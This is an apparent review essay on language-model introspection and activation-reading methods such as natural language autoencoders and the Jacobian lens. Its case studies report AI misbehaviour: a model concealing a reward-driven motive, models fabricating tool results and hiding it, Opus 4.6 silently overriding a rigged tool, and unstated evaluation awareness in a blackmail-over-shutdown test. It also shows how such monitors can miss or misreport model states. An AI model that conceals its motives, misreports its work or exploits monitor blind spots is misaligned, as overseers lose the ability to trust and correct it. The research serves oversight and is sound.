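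Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That dependence must be internal, not the result of the model reading its own earlier output. And the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, not just output a word that the injection made more likely. Haiku's account of carrying fails the first requirement. The successful injection trials are decent evidence for the first three, but Lindsey says they don't directly establish the fourth. Even in these trials, much of the reply may be invented. When Opus 4.1 called one injected thought "overly intense", nobody could check whether that described anything in its activations.

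### What the models detect

Later experiments on open models have narrowed the claim. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) again checked for a yes-bias, this time in small models, by asking questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Stronger injections made the models more inclined to say yes, but no better at detecting the injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and found little bias on factual questions but a lot on questions that resembled the injection prompt. At one setting, the model said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the best layers, it still reported real injections more often than it agreed to any of these false claims, so some of the detection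 was probably genuine.

The model was much worse at identifying the injected concept than at detecting that something had been injected. Detection reached 54 per cent at the best layer, but correct identification did not exceed 14 per cent at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple". A model with partial access to the concept should have made related guesses, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then makes up the content. When it does name the right concept, this may be because the injection makes that word more likely.

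*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether even the detection depends on internal states. In Lindsey's design, "my activations have been altered" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nothing is injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose neither. The researchers could not run the test on Claude because only Anthropic can inject anything into its activations.

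They also criticise another kind of test, in which researchers use a model's activations to sort inputs into two groups and the model has to predict the group for new inputs. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the model, so success didn't require access to the activations. Injection tests avoid this problem, but Singh and colleagues don't consider access enough for introspection. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became too large would detect many injections without representing its own states. They argue that researchers need evidence about the mechanism to distinguish such a program from introspection.

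*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had already traced the detection of injections in the open model Gemma 3 to two groups of features. One group makes the model answer "no" by default, and the other responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first. The model could distinguish real injections from empty trials only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Removing its refusal direction raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Models may therefore detect more than they report, perhaps because developers train them to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied an injection while its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting it. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per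 cent.

In September, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replied to the objection about anomalies. Zou and colleagues kept the text the same in every trial, injected a concept at one of ten marked positions or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three open models named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of the trials with an injection, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten positions. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. The scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the test used only concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials, and because the Llama model also reported a position in 37 per cent of the trials with no injection. The experiment also didn't ask the models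 to distinguish an injection from a strange prompt, which Singh and colleagues' models had failed to do.

Locating an injected vector may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one. In a fully pre-trained model, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. Even in a network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, because the architecture alone spreads a trace of the disturbance to later positions. A model could learn to detect this trace without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

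Much of the remaining dispute is over how strictly to define "introspection", which makes little difference to the addition case. Nothing unusual happened inside Haiku when it added 36 and 59, so even an excellent ability to detect anomalies would not have helped it know whether it had carried a one. Models also don't reliably report every planted state that affects them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states resembling pain, which changed a model's behaviour and which probes could still detect when it answered. The model reported these states no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

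### Training a model to explain itself

If ordinary training doesn't connect a model's explanations with its mechanisms, developers could try training that does. An experiment by Binder and colleagues gave some reason for optimism. A model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that describes the experiment, calls the overall evidence for self-access mixed.

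Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from behaviour to internals in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing interpretability methods to find what kind of text activates a given feature in a model, how the output would change if an activation came from a different prompt, and how the answer would change without certain words. They then trained a copy of the model to give the same answers. The last kind of question could apply to a hint such as "B", whose influence models often leave out of their written reasoning. For the first kind, they inserted the feature's direction into the copy's input as though it were a word.

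They also trained other models to describe the same target, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model giving the explanations | Agreement with existing feature labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, larger and more capable | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No model: reuse the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

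A perfect score is 100. The second column measures how well a description predicts where a direction is active, for whole activations that were not in the training data. On these, Llama-3.1-8B did far better than the larger Llama or Qwen. Li and colleagues call this privileged access, but the close relative did just as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar representations rather than from a model explaining itself.

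The training also depends on the methods that supply the answers. If a feature label is wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake, much as a reporter in the diamond vault would learn the mistakes of its human labellers. A version of Haiku trained on attribution graphs might well say that it had estimated the sum and looked up the last digit, but it could have learned that sentence by rote, as it presumably learned the one about carrying. A better test would be to replace the feature for 6 plus 9 and see whether the explanation changes along with the answer.

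### Shoppers and their stockings

People misreport the causes of their behaviour too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe what caused their choice, so when asked for their reasons they fall back on shared ideas about what usually causes such choices, like the quality of the fabric.

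Haiku's explanation fits this account well, except that the shared ideas are about how people add rather than how they shop. Lederman and Mahowald see another similarity in the injection experiments, where the model really does detect something unusual but invents an explanation of what it is. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also mentions a parallel with experiments in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the outcome of their choice. Lindsey made Opus 4.1 answer a question with an irrelevant word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for bread into its activations before that answer, it tended to say that it had meant the word, and made up a reason.

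The comparison with people is weakest for arithmetic itself. An adult who adds 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method works through the steps one at a time and can usually report them correctly. Haiku described a procedure that never took place, which is a different failure from that of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who were wrong about an influence they had never noticed. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a good deal about their current sensations and plans, even when they don't know what caused them. The injection experiments don't establish that a model knows as much about itself. People also explain themselves using shared ideas about human minds, but Haiku applied those ideas to a system that adds differently.

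Researchers can also check a model's explanation much more directly than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson showed that position mattered across many shoppers, but they couldn't prove that any particular shopper was wrong about her own choice. Lindsey and colleagues could trace how Haiku produced the specific answer it was explaining.

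## Natural language autoencoders: translating activations into English

Training a model to explain itself requires correct explanations to train on, and researchers rarely have them. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't need them, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One model describes an activation in English, and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain a good deal of information about it. A person reading the description may still not learn anything true, and most of the argument since May has been about whether readers do.

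### The round trip

The method uses three copies of the model under study. One stays unchanged and supplies activations, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through. Another, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The third, the reconstructor, turns text back into an activation. A training step goes like this:

1. Record an activation *h* from the unchanged model while it processes some text.
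2. Insert *h* into the verbaliser's prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which outputs a rebuilt activation, *ĥ*.
4. Adjust both models to reduce the error.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two activations:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original activation as the right answer. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to the best reconstructions. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

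fraction explained = 1 − loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gives a loss of 10 and the reconstructor's loss is 3, the fraction is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

An unmodified copy of the model wrote nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the verbaliser and reconstructor a "warm start" before the main training. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start brought the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

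The loss doesn't require the description to be in English or its meaning to relate to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. The warm start trains the verbaliser to write summaries, and a further penalty discourages it from drifting far from that style. To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. They still think enough training would eventually produce a code. They also accept that the warm start introduces unknown biases, because the verbaliser learned its style from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking.

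### Activation oracles

A related kind of activation reader, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation. Its developers train it on questions whose answers they know. For example, they can give a model a hidden instruction to bring quantum mechanics into a conversation, record an activation from a later message, and ask the oracle what the assistant is doing. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026), they also train it to answer yes-or-no questions and to predict the words before or after the activation.

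An investigator can ask an oracle directly about whatever matters. But like the reporter in the diamond vault, an oracle is trained only on cases where people already know the answer, so its other answers depend on how well that training generalises. The wording of a question can also lead the oracle towards an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings moved the scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. One oracle, given an activation from a question about bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

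A natural language autoencoder receives no question that could suggest an answer. If its description of an activation mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" The investigator also doesn't need to have thought of Russian beforehand. But the autoencoder may never mention what the investigator cares about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their oracles on only one narrow set of questions. Denamganaï notes that better-trained oracles have recovered secrets that developers had trained into a model and that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

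### A rhyme, a reward and a rigged tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests the model had picked the rhyme in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues had found with attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

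To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two outputs to steer Opus at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus's rhyme, possibly because the plan is spread over several positions or matters most at a different layer.

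Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the direction might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem by using a system prompt which stated that even numbers would earn a reward. When the user asked for a random odd number, Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered Opus with the difference between the two versions. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered in a random direction. They conclude that the description had captured what the model believed about its reward.

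*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading. The direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. On this reading, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it contains a belief or something else, such as a record of the instructions. This objection seems right. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

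Safety testing of Opus 4.6 produced a more realistic case. A user gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 while processing the question and had relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

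The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports the account of the arithmetic but provides no evidence about deception, so that part of the interpretation rests on the descriptions alone.

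The most persuasive case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The idea that the user's first language was Russian kept appearing in the descriptions long before the model wrote any Russian. In one conversation it appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they searched the data and found such examples. The case is persuasive because the descriptions only had to suggest where to look, and the data could have proved them wrong.

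### Evaluation awareness that a model does not state

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

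To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model found a reference to a test or benchmark in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic reports a rate of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions during programming, where the model never stated any suspicion. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but under 1 per cent on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. It exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

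Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote test questions to sound like real requests. For instance, a question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Rewriting the questions lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

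These checks show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld argue that it need not be a belief about being tested, because an activation that encoded only that a prompt seemed artificial, or was laid out like a benchmark, would respond to the same changes in the same way. The difference matters because a model might recognise the format of an exam question without behaving differently. Some descriptions explicitly refer to testing, such as "this is a safety evaluation context", but the checks cannot confirm that this wording is accurate.

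The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, it came out lower than the rate at which Opus openly mentioned a test, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can skip the relevant passage. But even at tokens right next to such a mention, the descriptions gave no sign of it. A low figure therefore doesn't show that a model took a scenario for real, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

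### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic also has a test with a known answer. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it thought would score well with a reward model, a program that rates replies during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these and conceal why. An AI auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to work out the motive behind the odd behaviour.

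Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. The autoencoder did not help auditors find more of the individual quirks. The results also depended on the choice of layer, because autoencoders that Anthropic trained at a later layer produced no references to reward models.

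Finding the motive at least four times as often is an improvement, although the auditor still failed in most attempts. The source of the information is less clear. The text used to train the autoencoder included none of the invented documents, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already knew about the Oxford study. It could have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model is trying to do, but it should matter to anyone who wants to know what information the model was using at that moment.

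### Confabulated details

The descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements with no sign of an intent to deceive. One description of the rabbit couplet included a quotation about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such text. To study the problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract each description's claims about the input and compare them with the text.

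The descriptions were right about the theme of a text more often than about names or quotations. False details were usually related to the subject. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers also generated descriptions at each text's last ten tokens and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true than those appearing at only one. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and repeated claims.

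The reconstructor might also help check a description's claims, because deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. However, the pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

These figures cover only claims about the conversation, but investigators most want claims about the model's reasoning. Repetition may be a poor guide to whether those claims are true. If a verbaliser learned during its warm start to interpret ordinary caution as suspicion of a test, it would probably make the same mistake at neighbouring tokens.

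### The same score with the meanings reversed

More training alone is unlikely to solve this problem, because the reconstruction score doesn't depend on what the words mean to a reader. Denamganaï proved this in late 2026. To see how the argument works, suppose a verbaliser produces only two descriptions, both accurate, and its reconstructor rebuilds both activations perfectly. If a new verbaliser swaps the two descriptions and a new reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activations, the reconstructions are still perfect, even though each activation now has the other's description.

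| What the activation represents | Text from the first pair | Text from the second pair | Reconstruction error, either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has recognised a test | "This is a test" | "This is a real user" | 0 |
| The model takes the user to be real | "This is a real user" | "This is a test" | 0 |

Both pairs get a perfect score, but anyone who took the second pair's English at face value would be wrong every time.

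The general proof is just as short. Let σ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, and σ⁻¹ the rule that undoes it. Write V for the verbaliser and R for the reconstructor, with the step on the right happening first. Then:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The two rules cancel out, so the reconstruction of every activation is unchanged, and so is any score that compares it with the original. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. This resembles Quine's rival translation manuals, except that here there may be a fact about which reading is right.

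The proof doesn't show that training produces swaps like this. The warm start and the penalty both favour ordinary meanings, and Denamganaï accepts that among autoencoders people actually train, better reconstruction might still go with more trustworthy text. But there is evidence that, in practice, an autoencoder can reconstruct well without producing trustworthy text. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible descriptions. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard one, but a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard one. The main training had reduced the standard autoencoder's share from 21 per cent.

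Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Reconstruction requires a text to identify an activation, but the text can do that without describing the activation correctly, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

### Picking the true account from a lineup

Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions help someone tell a true account from a false one. The experiment used published autoencoders for two open models, with 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of each conversation. The same model then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, so that a "reality-shifting" adventure might become a "time-traveling" one. Another language model, acting as the monitor, had to pick out the true account using either the transcript or the description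 of a single activation near the end.

Edited sentences can sound slightly unnatural, so a monitor might do fairly well with no useful evidence at all. To allow for this, Denamganaï ran each test again with evidence from the wrong conversation and calculated:

gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) ÷ (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

For Qwen, the monitor that used the descriptions scored 0.615 with the right evidence and 0.563 with the wrong evidence. The gain of 0.052 is about 12 per cent of the possible improvement of 0.437.

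| Evidence given to the monitor | Gain, Qwen | Gain, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 92–100% | 92–100% |
| Autoencoder's description | 12% | about 25% |
| Activation oracle's answer | not tested | 19% |
| List of likely words read from the activation | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The descriptions were much more useful for identifying the conversation an activation came from. On that task, monitors that used Qwen's descriptions or activations mostly gained 58 to 74 per cent. Denamganaï had predicted this difference because training rewards a description for fitting its own activation, but never for ruling out a similar but false account.

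The comparison puts the autoencoders at a disadvantage in some ways. One activation need not contain every detail of a conversation, and investigators normally read descriptions at many positions. Transcripts also scored high partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that a judge had already rejected after reading the transcript. The oracle received a single general request, "Describe this text", although its developers had trained it to answer specific questions. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt any particular detail in a description. A reader relying on the descriptions alone would often pick the wrong account, and the autoencoder isn't needed for facts like these when the transcript is available.

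A second experiment examined whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which the transcript cannot show. The models answered without writing any reasoning. As in the hint tests of written reasoning, a run without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. Some hints had, while others pointed to the option the model would have chosen anyway.

A probe on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish the two situations. It scored 0.72 and 0.73 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5. Monitors that used the descriptions gained at most 8 per cent. None of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint. They referred to the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due. So the activations held relevant information that the verbalisers left out. The finding is based on two fairly small models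 and one position in the text. Descriptions from elsewhere in the prompt might have included the hint.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

Even a correct description may reveal nothing about the model beyond the text it was processing. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two activation readers. They released the study in September 2025, before Anthropic published its autoencoders. One reader, LIT, was trained on questions with known answers, much like an activation oracle. The other, Patchscopes, used a language model with no extra training.

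Previous researchers had tested such readers with questions like which currency is used in a country mentioned in the input. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary language model that had only the input text. With Llama 3.1, this model got 64 per cent right on average, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes got 38 per cent. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a reader has extracted anything from the activations beyond what the text alone provides.

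Li and colleagues then trained the model under study, but not the readers, on facts about invented people. Both readers scored zero on every question. When the researchers instead trained the readers on the facts, but not the model under study, the readers gave the "right" answer 12 to 50 per cent of the time. These answers can't have come from the model under study, so a reader that reported only what was in its activations should not have given them. Some may have been lucky guesses, because each question had few possible answers.

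An autoencoder's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two contain nearly the same information. This makes a mismatch between them less likely, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a fact in the description came from the model's activations or from the verbaliser itself. The test with the planted motive has this difficulty.

Some evidence points the other way. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group, an author's native language or the period in which a book was written. They worded each request in 32 ways, and for almost all of them the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text. The descriptions evidently brought out information that the model had but didn't use when asked. However, this information could also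 be inferred from the text, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result and hid that it had done so. Some descriptions of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1 per cent of descriptions from honest transcripts similarly suggested fabrication. This result is close to what an overseer would want from the method, because a transcript alone can't always show whether a model registered that its answer was made up.

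### Audits of the score

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on particular claims in a description. Dingeto changed 1,517 claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because the same kind of test often missed information known to be present. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but removing the content words ruined the reconstruction. Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score depends mainly on the gist of the description.

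Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the two models developed private codes, in which the verbaliser wrote something false that the reconstructor relied on but a separately trained reconstructor mostly could not use. Such codes are less evident in the published autoencoders. Denamganaï found that Gemma's reconstructor, given Qwen's descriptions, distinguished true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

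Denamganaï cites several other audits. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but took this as evidence that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Anurin concluded that published autoencoders largely summarise the prompt. Blank and colleagues found that nearly every description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted, and had little confidence in the claims they could not check.

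Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the reader. During training, developers would add small probes that keep chosen facts easy to extract from the activations. They could then check a description against a new, independent probe. In a test on a small language model, such a probe scored true claims higher than false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the extra training. It worked nearly as well when an adversary had edited the descriptions to be false but still get a good reconstruction score. However, developers have to choose the facts in advance, whereas a natural language autoencoder can reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

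### What the method's authors concede

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already accepted much of this in May. They wrote that nothing in the training objective ties the text to the meaning of the activation, and that the verbaliser could infer things the activation does not contain. Some information may also be impossible for a model to put into words. They present the method mainly as a source of hypotheses that investigators should confirm by other means. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so it is impractical to cover the whole of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

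Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the descriptions can be wrong, but titled it "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld object that many more people will read the announcement than the technical paper. They worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a worrying one as proof of innocence. The second mistake would be especially easy to make, because the descriptions omitted suspicions that Opus stated openly in the blackmail test.

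The November paper by Bazzani and Mossing is the closest thing to a reply to the later criticism, since Mossing is also an author of the original study. They don't discuss Denamganaï's proof, which dates from about the same time, but some of their results suggest a similar conclusion. All their measures of usefulness improved early in training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an investigator with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

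Their scores for detecting the influence of a hint didn't improve with further training or any change to the method. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probes did find some of this information, though in different models and at a different position in the text.

Giving the verbaliser activations from many layers and earlier positions improved most of the other results. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by having a judge model reward true statements and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they did it only briefly at the end. The judge can check a description against the text before the activation and sample continuations, but it cannot check claims about the model's inner state and is instructed neither to reward nor to penalise them.

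## The Jacobian lens and the part of a model that can be put into words

A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe another's activations, and the describing model can make things up. In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, which reads activations with a fixed calculation instead of a second model. Its output is only a ranked list of tokens, many of them whole words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) used the lens to look for the part of a model's processing that the model could put into words. By the paper's measure, this part makes up at most about a tenth of the activation, but much of the model's unwritten reasoning depends on it.

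### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older technique, takes an activation from partway through the network and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into token scores:

logit lens scores = *W* × norm(*h*)

Here *h* is the activation, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and *W* is the table of weights that scores each token in the vocabulary. The result is the token the model would rank highest if the remaining layers added nothing.

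This works well near the end of the network. Earlier layers encode information differently, so the top tokens there often make no sense. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do to an activation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. For each layer *ℓ*, Gurnee and colleagues calculated:

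*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(last, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

In this formula, *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in the text, and *h*(last, *t*′) is the activation after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The symbol ∂ stands for a very small change. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's final step:

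lens readout = softmax(*W* × norm(*J*(*ℓ*) × *h*(*ℓ*, *t*)))

Softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. Without *J*, the formula is the logit lens.

The averaging separates what the model could say about an activation from how it uses that activation in one particular prompt. Suppose an activation represents France. It might make "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "euro" more likely in a question about money. Over many unrelated prompts, these effects should mostly average out, leaving a general tendency to say "France" where the word fits.

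*J-Space* (2026), an independent guide to the method, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and had it as the top token from layers 22 to 24.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model simply counted to five, but in the middle layers the lens's top tokens included "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress through the count. In the last few layers, the list switched to the next token of the output. "Consciousness" is unsurprising after an instruction to introspect, and doesn't show that the model was examining itself. "Halfway" is more informative, because neither the prompt nor the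 output contained it.

### The J-space

At each layer the lens gives every token a direction, called its J-lens vector. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so a mixture of enough vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as everything one can build by adding up a small number of J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, in positive amounts. Any activation then splits into two parts:

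*h* = (*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ) + remainder

The part in brackets is the closest match to *h* in the J-space. To set the limit on the number of vectors, the researchers added them until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this usually happened at about 25 vectors.

The J-space part explained at most about 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean it contains 10 per cent of the information. Dictionary features outside the J-space are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, so much of the remainder may be of little interest to an overseer.

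To find out what a concept in the J-space does, Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. They measure how much of each concept's J-lens vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Report, control and silent reasoning

In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was high on the lens's list. When the researchers swapped soccer for rugby, the model said "Rugby" instead.

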